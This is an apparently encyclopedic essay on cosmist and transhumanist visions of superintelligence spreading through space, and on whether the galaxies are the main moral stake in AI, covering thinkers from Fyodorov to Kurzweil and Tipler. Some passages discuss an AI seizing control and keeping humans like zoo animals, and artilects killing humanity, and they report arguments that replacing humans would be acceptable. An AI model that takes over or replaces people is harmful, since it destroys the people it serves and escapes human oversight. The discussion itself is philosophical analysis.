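# Cosmist visions of superintelligence in space, and whether the galaxies are the main moral stake in AI

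## What is meant by saying that AI puts galaxies at stake

Some philosophers, futurists and AI researchers believe that decisions about AI this century may determine what happens to billions of galaxies. They expect someone to build a superintelligence, an artificial mind or system of minds that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They think it could send machines to other stars and later to other galaxies, take apart what it found there, and use the matter and energy to pursue its goals. Depending on those goals, the galaxies might hold an immense number of good lives, nothing that anyone would value, or a great deal of suffering.

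Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop building towards superintelligence, make a recent version of this claim in *Losing the Future*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the speed of light and the expansion of space prevent any disaster on Earth from affecting "more than a few billion galaxies". Within that region, they fear a future in which, ten thousand years from now, shells of solar collectors surround every star out to ten thousand light years and nobody is happy about any of it.

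"Galaxies at risk" is a label for presenting AI risk as mainly the risk of losing the use of distant matter and energy, ahead of jobs, elections or even the lives of people now on Earth. The label belongs to no particular author or school.

This framing has become fairly common. In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander teased well-off readers who feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" after powerful AI arrived. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he told them that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, their worst case was a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to the head of an AI company. *On Owning Galaxies* criticizes people who seriously expect to trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and attributes this expectation to a lack of imagination. The framing also appears in policy writing, though less openly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*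 recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team removed the question of who gets how many galaxies from the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington.

The epilogue of *AI 2040* lets people sell their claims on space. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich could permanently buy up other people's galaxies. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, and more energy allows a longer life, so the paper concludes that the owner of a single galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. Both sides assume, at least for the sake of argument, that the galaxies are available to claim.

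### Three separate claims

People who talk of galaxies at stake usually have three claims in mind at once:

- The descriptive claim is that a superintelligence could reach distant galaxies and rebuild them, and that choices people make fairly soon could settle how.
- The evaluative claim is that this would be very good or very bad, by an amount that dwarfs anything that has happened on Earth.
- The priority claim is that this stake should therefore dominate decisions about AI, ahead of its effects on people alive now.

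The descriptive claim depends on physics, engineering and some guesswork about politics, and a person could assess it without holding any view on ethics. The evaluative claim belongs to moral philosophy. The priority claim requires both, along with a rule for weighing huge but uncertain outcomes against modest but likely ones, and some reason to think that people today can change the odds. Much of the disagreement is about whether the priority claim follows from the other two.

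### What the descriptive claim assumes

Most versions start from the Singularity, a predicted period in which machines improve machines so fast that human life changes beyond what we can foresee. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this idea fairly concrete in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The claim that galaxies are at stake does not depend on this speed, since a superintelligence that took five centuries to arrive could still set out for them. The Singularity adds the expectation that superintelligence will arrive soon enough for people now alive to decide what happens to the galaxies.

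Two movements give reasons for wanting such a future. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing. A transhumanist need not care about space. Cosmism is the view that the spread of life or intelligence through the universe is a goal or duty, and it has an older Russian form and a recent AI-centred one. The futurist David Wood, in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, warns against assuming that all transhumanists or all cosmists think alike.

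The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The accelerating expansion of space limits it by creating an event horizon, which *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. A signal sent from Earth today will never reach a galaxy beyond that distance, and most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already past it. The region that a signal could still reach is called the affectable universe.

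Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, puts the total at about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, that is four billion galaxies, which agrees with the figure from Yudkowsky and Soares. The entry also estimates that if solar panels around each star powered computers running minds like ours, the endowment would yield at least 10⁵⁴ years of good-quality life. The entry calls this calculation "extreme handwaving", so the result is best read as very large but imprecise.

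Even if a superintelligence could reach the galaxies, it is a further claim that choices made this century could settle how they are used. This claim is rather strange, since little of what people decided in the distant past has lasted. MacAskill defends it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that in the past, rulers died, their heirs held different values, and new inventions upset the old order, but that advanced AI could end all of this. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. The result would be value lock-in, where one set of values gains lasting control over the future.

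Settling space might have a similar effect even without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first may hold them indefinitely, and MacAskill thinks the first claims could come early. He estimates that launching small probes to the rest of the Milky Way and to the other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so the way people first divide them could matter for a very long time. Whether defence would be easier is highly uncertain, since nobody knows how a war between stars would go, and MacAskill calls lasting effects of this kind only "reasonably likely".

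### What the evaluative claim adds

Nothing so far implies that it would be good or bad for a superintelligence to rebuild the galaxies. The danger is usually called existential risk, meaning a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligence or permanently and drastically curtail what it could achieve. An existential catastrophe can happen without human extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as humans keep giant pandas. Humans might also die out and leave successors who do wonderful things with the galaxies, which need not be a catastrophe on this definition.

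The definition leaves open what would be worth achieving. Yudkowsky and Soares want galaxies "full of entities who care about one another, having fun". Others worry first about suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that nobody can confidently rule out AI futures with large amounts of suffering, so AI should matter as much to altruists who want to prevent suffering as to those who hope for a utopia. A risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth is called an s-risk. Someone who takes s-risks to be the main danger may regard an empty galaxy as a fairly good result, and so may agree that the galaxies matter enormously but doubt that anyone should settle them.

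### Why the priority claim does not follow automatically

Arguments for the priority claim usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also make civilisation 5% worse for the rest of time. If survival without that government scores 100 and extinction scores 0, the expected value is 0.99 × 100, or 99, without the government and 95 with it. On these figures the world government is the worse choice, even though it removes the risk of extinction.

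Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes them the main priority in the most important decisions. Applying expected value to the cosmic endowment leads towards the strong version, because if one possible outcome contains 10⁵⁴ years of good life, a tiny change in its probability outweighs anything that could happen to the eight billion people now alive.

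Someone could accept the descriptive claim in full and still reject the priority claim. The Forethought essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live freely and very happily, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, with no war and little suffering. A person might be offered a choice between a guarantee of that world and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance that a benevolent superintelligence will fill the galaxies with good lives.

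If value simply adds up, the gamble has by far the higher expected value. A common-sense utopia that lasted a billion years would contain 10²⁰ years of life. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10⁵⁴ years is worth 10⁵¹ in expectation, or 10³¹ times as much. Yet the essay reports its authors' common-sense intuition that no future is good enough to justify such a gamble, and many readers will probably feel the same. Someone could accept all the astrophysics and still turn the gamble down, perhaps because they think that value has an upper limit, so that each further galaxy of happy people adds less than the one before. They would still have every reason to fear an AI that might kill everyone, but their reason would be the loss of the common-sense utopia rather than the loss of the galaxies.

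In an essay in Common Dreams (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer discussed the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's view that intelligent life is probably so rare that humans may be alone in the galaxy, and that choices made now may determine whether billions of stars ever have inhabitants. Singer granted that this could be true, but he still asked what people should do about it and did not treat the number of stars as an answer.

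Even people who accept all three claims may not need the last one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the prospect of AI killing everyone alive is reason enough to stop. They discuss the galaxies partly for readers who worry that protecting present people is selfish towards future minds. Wood suspects that longtermist arguments persuade only a small minority of rather intellectual people, and says that in his experience they do not guide daily decisions in Silicon Valley. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that people who talk about galaxies base their decisions on them.

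### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

The phrase "astronomical waste" is common in this debate and has two meanings, which have different implications for AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) to mean what is lost through delay, since stars are burning now with nobody to use their light. He estimated that each second of delay in settling just our own supercluster of galaxies forgoes the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on his most conservative assumptions.

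Later writers often mean the loss from never expanding, for example because an asteroid or a hostile AI kills everyone first. They may also mean the loss from expanding under a system that makes nothing good of what it reaches. Bostrom's paper also deals with these losses, but under the heading of existential risk. The vocabulary has stayed loose, even in descriptions of Bostrom's own work. The title of his San Francisco talk, "Astronomical stakes", suggests the loss of everything, but the organisers, EA Global (2015), described it as a talk about the opportunity costs of delayed technological development.

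Both losses are vast, but the loss from delay is a tiny fraction of the loss from never expanding. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a ten-year delay would lose something like a few billionths of the total, while a failure to expand would forfeit all of it. Bostrom therefore held that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The loss from delay is a reason to build superintelligence as soon as possible, but the possibility of never expanding, or of expanding badly, is a reason to wait for as long as waiting makes a disaster less likely.

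## Cosmist and transhumanist reasons for spreading intelligence into space

Unused galaxies are a waste only if somebody has a good reason to settle them. People have offered such reasons since the nineteenth century, long before anyone expected machines to do it. Most fall into four groups: a duty to the dead or the unborn, the value of life or intelligence as such, survival, and human destiny. Only some would still apply if humans died out and left machines behind. Two people can therefore agree that intelligence should fill the cosmos and still disagree about whether to build a superintelligence that might wipe out humanity.

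### A duty to the dead, or to the unborn

Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, believed that the living have a duty to bring back everyone who has ever died, which he called the "common task". Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) explain in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* that he expected people to do this physically and together, rather than treat it as an article of faith. Medzibrodszky, who has written a thesis on him, points out that Russian has two words for resurrection and that Fyodorov emphasized the active one, *voskreshenie*. He wrote during a time of famines and called progress "true hell" because he thought it let each generation enjoy comforts that its ancestors had suffered for.

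Fyodorov's plan to resurrect the dead involved space for practical reasons. According to Elhefnawy (2008), he thought people would have to gather data from space to trace the particles that once made up their ancestors' bodies. Franetovich, writing in the art journal e-flux, also notes that every past generation returning at once would overcrowd the Earth, so many people would have to move to other planets.

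Fyodorov cared about particular people and did not want to fill planets for the sake of numbers. Moynihan (2020) reports in *Greening the Heavens* that he regarded procreation as submission to blind evolution, and that the idea of carrying commerce to other worlds revolted him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, he thought that someone else can take the place of a fellow citizen or a comrade, but nobody can take the place of a relative one loves. On this view, no number of happy strangers in other galaxies would make up for the loss of one relative.

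Fyodorov's reason for going to space therefore requires that humans exist, at least at the end. A machine that had outlived everybody could in principle still resurrect them all, though he wanted every living person to take part. He also held that "for the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead", in a translation that the Mormon Transhumanist Association quotes in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*. Nobody knows how to rebuild a person whose brain decayed centuries ago, or whether the necessary information still exists anywhere. If it does not, the duty to resurrect the dead gives no reason to go to space.

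Longtermists emphasize a duty to the unborn rather than to the dead. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks* compares longtermism with Russian cosmism and considers what each owes to Christianity. A large difference is that the dead were particular people, with names and relatives, while nobody yet knows who the unborn will be. This makes it easier to extend the duty to other kinds of being. The political theorists Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), report that Bostrom and his colleagues thought present humans had a special obligation to bring about the descendants with the highest moral capacity, whether biological or machine. On that view, humans could disappear without anyone having failed in the duty, as long as good enough successors replaced them.

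### The value of life and intelligence as such

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the rocket equation and had Fyodorov as a mentor in his youth, cared less than Fyodorov about particular people. Moynihan says Tsiolkovsky tried to calculate the ratio of living to lifeless matter in the universe because he thought a universe with more life was more valuable. He proposed raising the ratio by turning hollowed-out asteroids into small floating gardens.

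Tsiolkovsky cared at least as much about the quality of life in space as about its spread. In *The Cosmic Philosophy* (Tsiolkovsky 1981), written in 1935 shortly before he died, he reasoned that stars differ in age, so many inhabited planets must be billions of years ahead of Earth. Their inhabitants would find space travel as easy as people find rail travel. They would also remember the pain of their own evolution and want to spare others. When they came to a world of primitive animals, they would kill the animals with as little suffering as possible and replace them with "their perfect breed". He asked whether this was cruel, and answered that the animals would otherwise go on tormenting one another for millions of years. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he suggested the gentler method of stopping the imperfect from reproducing.

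He thought everyone had a personal stake in this. He believed that every atom will sooner or later become part of a living creature again, and that the dead do not notice time passing, so each piece of matter in effect lives one continuous life. That life will be good only if there are no suffering creatures for the matter to become part of.

Much of this is weak. There is no evidence of older civilisations, and Tsiolkovsky had to explain why none had come to Earth. He suggested that they leave a few promising planets alone in the hope of an exceptional result. He also conceded that nobody remembers past lives, so it is hard to see how an atom, or anyone else, would benefit. But the moral step does not depend on aliens or atoms. If it is right to replace suffering animals with happier beings, it is right for whoever is first able to do it, and it seems right to replace humans too. Tsiolkovsky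 accepted this, and expected that in a billion years "nothing imperfect like modern plants, animals and man" would remain on Earth. It is hard to see how he could have objected to a superintelligence that painlessly replaced humanity with something happier.

The British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon asked more directly what expansion was for. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (Crawford, 2012) discusses a lecture he gave to the British Interplanetary Society in 1948. Wealth from other planets did not impress him, and he told the society's members that if their work merely debauched mankind with riches, "you had better all stop paying your subscriptions". He considered the wish to leave a mark on the universe fairly harmless, but no more than that. In his view, the chance to develop new kinds of mind justified the effort. People would alter the planets, breed human or "quasi-human"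 races to suit them, and pool the very different experience of these races in a "commonwealth of worlds".

Stapledon based this on his belief that the lifeless universe could know itself only through beings that experience it. Since the stars are running down, he saw a "race between cosmical fulfilment and cosmical death".

Crawford agrees with much of this but not all of it. Stapledon insisted that all sufficiently developed minds would share the same values and called any other view nonsense, but Crawford regards this as little more than an assertion. He also points out that if the aim is for the universe to know itself, success depends on how many civilisations there are, and they do not need to be in contact. He thinks the absence of any sign of aliens may mean that the galaxy has no other civilisations, in which case its future depends on us.

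Stapledon's reason applies to nonhuman minds, but only if they are conscious. A superintelligence without experiences could rebuild every star without making the universe any more aware.

### Survival

Stapledon acknowledged the influence of J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, in the preface to his novel *Star Maker* (1937), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*. Bernal began from the limits of the Earth in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). Even the richest society on its surface would depend on the accidents of geology and catch only about one two-billionth of the sun's energy.

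Bernal therefore imagined hollow globes ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids, each holding twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would multiply and compete for sunlight and raw material. Eventually this competition, or the knowledge that the sun was about to fail, would drive some colony to another star, on a voyage of hundreds or thousands of years. Its successors would turn the stars into efficient heat engines instead of letting them burn freely. He thought intelligent organisation could prolong the life of the universe millions of millions of times in this way.

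Bernal and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane both began with a threat to humanity, but imagined something other than humanity surviving it. Bernal expected people to replace most of their bodies with machinery, because an organic body needs air, water and warmth, which space lacks. In the end he saw an advantage in having no organic material at all. Bell and Taillandier describe a similar story that Haldane published in 1927. Humans wreck the Earth in their search for energy, and most of them do nothing about it, but a small minority escapes to Venus and becomes a separate species.

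Survival is also a reason to settle far less than billions of galaxies. A few self-sufficient colonies would be enough to protect against an asteroid or a war, and the sun has billions of years left. Only someone who wants to outlast the stars has a reason to reorganise them on Bernal's scale. Colonies would probably be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence, since it could follow the colonists.

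### Human destiny

Survival was only one of Bernal's reasons. He thought people used to living in space would be unlikely to stop until they had colonised most of the universe, and he called daring and experiment "the essential quality of life". His view is partly a prediction (he gave his whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance) and partly an ideal of how to live.

The Extropians, a group of libertarian transhumanists, adopted a similar ideal as a principle they called boundless expansion. Bell and Taillandier trace the group to 1988, when Max More and Tom W. Bell, then students in California, started the magazine *Extropy*. More held that no natural, moral or religious limit on a person's self-transformation was legitimate, and he looked forward to new species branching off from humanity. He valued space partly as a way to escape governments. He expected the Earth to remain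 "statist" and thought that a civilisation spread among the stars would give people far more room to try out different societies. Because this kind of destiny belongs to individuals, the people who want it must survive to reach it, though perhaps not in human form.

Others have attributed this destiny to the universe. In *The Will of the Universe*, Tsiolkovsky expected the will of the cosmos to show itself on Earth one day as the highest intelligence. Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist who counts himself and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel among today's leading cosmists, holds a newer version of this view. In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) supports a movement that wants people to develop AI as fast as possible.

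Prisco explains its reasoning with the second law of thermodynamics, which says that a closed system tends towards maximum disorder. He draws on a theory from the physicist Jeremy England that pockets of order, such as living things, speed this up by absorbing usable energy and giving off waste. Prisco compares them to a teenager who messes up a room much faster than it would get messy if left alone. He concludes that highly ordered systems, such as a technological civilisation, serve the "will of the universe" by growing, and that people should help them grow.

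Even if the physics is right, this does not follow. Water tends to run downhill, and nobody thinks that people have a duty to help it. Prisco himself rejects the indifference to human suffering that he finds in the philosopher Nick Land, who influenced the movement. He argues that human wishes are also part of the universe's will. But then so are the wishes of people who want AI to stop, and appealing to the universe's will cannot settle the argument.

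Prisco thinks our cosmic role is to give life to a superior species, and he calls this "a beautiful destiny". This destiny does not strictly require humans, but he expects the new species to take us along, perhaps as copies of human minds inside larger artificial ones.

The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, did not share this enthusiasm and thought travel to other planets belonged only to the remote future. He even thought the Earth's roundness was useful because it forced people to live together and so helped to unify them.

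### Who would run the expansion

People who wanted to spread intelligence into space have had very different politics. Bell and Taillandier compare six thinkers, from the socialists of the 1920s to Bostrom.

| Thinker | Who would govern | What space is for |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Bernal | A world government guided by scientists | A home for humanity's successors |
| Huxley | Nation states, with international bodies and a shared world culture to bring them together | Nothing in the near future |
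| F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist of the 1970s | No government; computer networks let everyone take part in decisions directly | Orbital societies free of scarcity |
| More | No state, or almost none; markets and private contracts | A refuge from states |
| Bostrom | States and companies that coordinate, and perhaps one superintelligent decision-maker | A source of resources |

Bell and Taillandier find that these thinkers expected more from redesigning human beings than from better institutions, put humanity or its successors ahead of any nation, and gave a leading role to a small group, usually scientists or entrepreneurs. But a Marxist who wants a world state and an anarchist who wants no state share little of a programme, which is a reason to be cautious about the charge that such movements form a single ideology.

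Bernal's idea that a small group would lead the way matters more for AI. He imagined that about a tenth of the world's population, made up of technicians and experts, might separate from the rest and remake itself. The others would be well fed and would probably leave the experts alone. If they ever realised that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to do anything about it. The experts would move into space, and the Earth might become a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were in one. Bernal thought this should please both sides, although he admitted that the scientists of his day would be shocked at the idea of abandoning the rest of mankind.

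### Build the machines, or refuse

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted that such a split would lead to a war that would kill billions. He called machines vastly more intelligent than any human "artilects", people who want to build them Cosmists, and people who want to prevent this Terrans. Prisco's *Cosmists and Terrans in space* (Mindplex, 2025) takes up the argument and quotes Goertzel's definitions, in which Terrans treat the good of humanity as "the ultimate value", while Cosmists care more about "the flourishing of intelligence and life and complexity throughout the universe" than about humanity as a species. Goertzel calls himself a Cosmist in a wider sense that includes this one.

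The case for building artilects is roughly that minds matter because of what they can think and feel, whatever their species. If artilects would surpass humans by as much as humans surpass bacteria, refusing to build them would give up most of the value the future could contain, for the sake of one species that will not last forever anyway. Prisco regards conscious AIs as his descendants and does not much mind whether his descendants are organic. He also thinks proposals to stop AI are dangerous because they would leave the technology to countries such as China and to terrorist groups. Humans might also benefit. Prisco hopes most artilects will eventually move to the stars and leave the solar system to humans who want to stay as they are.

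A Terran would first object that billions of people might die for a project they never agreed to. Terrans fear that, as Bernal remarked, these people would notice too late. Calling the machines our children does not answer the objection if they kill us. People are entitled to care especially about their own families, and a Terran feels the same way about humanity as a couple who would not give up their children for cleverer ones.

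The Terran can also doubt that artilects would be worth the sacrifice. A machine might be extremely intelligent without being conscious or having good goals. Moynihan quotes a 1964 letter in which the physicist Freeman Dyson warned that intelligence might turn out to be "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation", able to cross a galaxy in a few million years. Prisco gives little reason to expect that artilects would leave the solar system alone when they could use it.

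Finally, people can later reverse a decision to refuse, but they cannot reverse their own deaths. Bostrom's estimate of the losses from delay implies that even someone with purely Cosmist values would lose very little by waiting to find out whether safe artilects are possible. This is probably the hardest Terran argument for a Cosmist to dismiss. However, it supports a long delay better than a permanent ban, and it assumes that everyone can be persuaded or compelled to wait, which Prisco doubts.

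Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with the machines. De Garis and Goertzel think this would fail because the artificial part of a cyborg would dwarf the human part. Goertzel compares merging to combining a human brain with a cockroach's. Terrans would then hate cyborgs as much as they hated artilects. Prisco replies that a small part can shape a large one, as a child's early years shape the adult. This may be true if the machine part grows slowly around the person, but people who decline to merge would still have no protection.

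Most of the reasons for expansion do not settle de Garis's question alone. Someone who wants humans to survive should refuse to build artilects, at least while the danger is serious. Someone who wants any intelligence from Earth to survive might build them if they expected the machines to outlast us. On Stapledon's view it would matter whether the artilects were conscious, and on Tsiolkovsky's whether they were happy. Only two positions clearly favour building them even if it kills everyone: that intelligence or complexity is valuable whatever form it takes, and that humanity exists to produce its successor.

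Fyodorov, the founder of Russian cosmism, wanted humanity to expand into space for the sake of human beings, above all those who had already died. He wanted to bring the dead back to life, and machines that killed the living would add to the number of people to be revived. He therefore held neither view, and he would probably count as a Terran by Goertzel's definitions.

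## How the Singularity came to include the galaxies

Bernal and Tsiolkovsky expected the settlement of space to be slow, but later writers expected the Singularity to bring it soon. Superintelligence doesn't obviously lead to space settlement, because a machine smarter than everyone on Earth would still be as far from the stars as we are. "Singularity" also has three rather different meanings, which go back to the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and only Kurzweil's includes expansion into the galaxies.

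### An explosion, and a wall across the future

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed anyone at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, called the result an "explosion", after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He would not guess what principles its successors would use.

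If the premise is true, at least one round of improvement follows, but the argument leaves open how many rounds there will be and how much each will add. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Even if the rounds never stop, the machine never becomes more than about 21% more capable than it was at the start. If every round adds 10%, fifty rounds make it more than a hundred times as capable. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on reinvesting such gains as an open problem.

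Good's argument has no premise about space. It implies expansion into other galaxies only if the machines improve enough to do engineering on the scale of stars and they, or whoever directs them, have a use for more than one star. A machine that faithfully served eight billion people on Earth might not need to leave for a very long time.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from networks and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. Any of these routes would lead to a point "where our models must be discarded". Science fiction writers had noticed this early, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had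 once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, along with galactic empires, but Vinge wrote that even interplanetary empires now lay behind the wall.

This counts against any confident forecast about galaxies. If nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do, nobody can predict or rule out that they will take stars apart. To make a forecast, one has to assume that some things are true of almost any mind, for example that more matter and energy would help it with almost any goal. Vinge briefly speculated himself. In the best future he could imagine, minds might live as long as they could make the universe last, but a mind that never grew would eventually resemble "a repeating tape loop". A mind that must keep growing will eventually need more than one planet can supply, and this is probably the closest his paper comes to giving a reason for expansion into space.

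### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as a period of extremely fast change on a curve that began with the first atoms. He explains the curve by a "law of accelerating returns", under which each advance supplies better tools to make the next, so progress is exponential. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each building on the information processing of the one before.

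| Epoch | What carries the information | What opens the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Carbon compounds become complex enough to copy themselves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | DNA produces animals with brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Humans combine abstract thought with a useful thumb and make tools |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
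| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains joined to machines | Intelligence, by now mostly nonbiological, spreads from Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | Nothing; Kurzweil calls this the destiny of the universe |

The Singularity begins in the fifth epoch and reaches the galaxies in the sixth. Kurzweil (2002) had already described the step between them in *The Intelligent Universe*. Computation can grow "in", by using finer pieces of matter, or "out", by using more matter. At present it mostly grows in, as engineers shrink transistors. He expected further shrinking to become very hard somewhere below the scale of the atom. By some time in the 22nd century, he thought, nearly all the usable matter and energy in the solar system would be computing about as efficiently as physics permits, and further growth would have to be outward.

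Kurzweil calculated that intelligence would fill the universe within 300 years if the speed of light turned out not to be a limit, which he called a conjecture. He reasoned that computing capacity was multiplying by at least 10³ every decade, so thirty decades would multiply it by 10⁹⁰, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits.

Computing has followed the curve over the period that people have measured. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book came out. But growth has not sped up as he expected. In 2002 he said that the price-performance of computing was doubling in less than a year and that the doubling time was shrinking. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months. At that rate, capacity grows about 180 times in a decade,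 rather than the 1,000 times that yearly doubling would give, and his 300 years become 400.

The speed of light is a much bigger problem. Shrinking components can sustain exponential growth for a while, but taking territory at a limited speed cannot. A civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light for *t* years fills a sphere whose volume is proportional to *t*³, so each doubling of its territory takes about 26% of the time it has already spent expanding. After a thousand years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. In Kurzweil's 300 years the civilisation would get 300 light years from home, a small fraction of the Milky Way's width. Accelerating returns might explain how intelligence fills the solar system, but not how it reaches other galaxies.

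Kurzweil's argument also assumes that minds will never stop wanting more. In 2002 he said that wanting greater horizons was the nature of intelligence and evolution. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) told an interviewer that he supposed saturating our area of the universe with intelligence was "an end in itself". That is a value, much like Goertzel's Cosmism, and trends in the price of computing can't show that future minds will share it.

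If the universe is destined to reach Kurzweil's sixth epoch, it is hard to see what could be at stake. According to Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a journalist's account of the movement, Yudkowsky used to challenge Kurzweil from the audience at his talks, asking whether the Singularity would be good and how anyone could influence it, and Kurzweil could not tell him. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil was only promising more of the last century's progress, whereas the Singularity Yudkowsky foresaw could go very well or very badly depending on how people prepared for it. This is a little unfair to Kurzweil's 2005 book, which warns that the Singularity will also make people better at acting on their destructive inclinations. Still, the idea that AI puts galaxies at stake combines the scale of Kurzweil's vision with Yudkowsky's view that the outcome is uncertain.

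### Moravec's robots and Tipler's Omega Point

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought competition would drive the expansion. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), he reasoned that robots are far better suited to space than humans are, so space will be theirs. As they fill it and the frontier shrinks, success will depend on making better use of the matter they already hold. He expected the best use to be computation, so the inhabited part of the universe would gradually become one enormous computer network.

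This explains the motive for expansion better than Kurzweil's account does. If some robots expand and others do not, the ones that do will end up with most of the matter, even if no robot believes that expansion is anyone's destiny. But the argument requires many competing machines, and a single superintelligence without rivals could choose not to expand.

Moravec also estimated how much room there would be. He put the solar system at about 10⁵⁶ atoms and assumed that 100 atoms could store one bit. A person with a simulated body and surroundings would need about 10¹⁸ bits, and a city of a million people 10²⁴. One solar system could then hold 10³⁰ cities, and a galaxy 10⁴¹. He gives 10⁵¹ for the visible universe, although his figures multiply to 10⁵². The estimate covers storage but not the energy needed to run the cities. It also assumes that the sun, which contains nearly all the atoms in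 the solar system, would be dismantled.

He did not expect humans to get much out of this. He compared a human mind in such a network to someone in a heavy diving suit among dolphins. To keep up, he thought, it would have to replace its parts until nothing human remained. He was at first more hopeful about humans on Earth. In *The Age of Robots*, he imagined people living comfortably off taxes on robot industries and building laws into the robots' software to keep them safe, with a planetary defence in case of trouble from elsewhere in the solar system. But in a 1995 interview with Wired, partly reproduced by Elon University, he described a sphere of cyberspace expanding towards Earth behind a shell of robots and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions."

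The physicist Frank Tipler wanted intelligence to fill the universe and continue forever. He took the name "Omega Point" from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who had imagined a final point towards which everything was heading. In Tipler's version, the universe stops expanding and collapses in a finite time, but the available energy and the number of possible computations have no limit, so life can have infinitely many experiences before the end. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, argues that this requires a closed universe, which has a finite volume and no edge, and that there must be no event horizons cutting regions off from one another. He thinks a collapse without event horizons would be infinitely improbable unless life steered it, and concludes that the second law of thermodynamics requires life to survive to the end.

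In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The philosopher Clément Vidal points out in *The Beginning and the End* (2013) that this counts against Tipler's theory, which requires the universe to collapse. The cosmologist George Ellis had already called Tipler's book about the theory a "masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a 1994 review.

Tipler replied in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model as a Theory of Everything* (2007) by proposing that future life will annihilate protons and similar particles for energy. Otherwise, he argued, the universe "would accelerate forever", which would contradict quantum theory. Nobody knows how to do this, and Tipler assumes that life will find a way largely because his theory requires it. Most galaxies are also already beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth, so life from here could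 not annihilate their matter.

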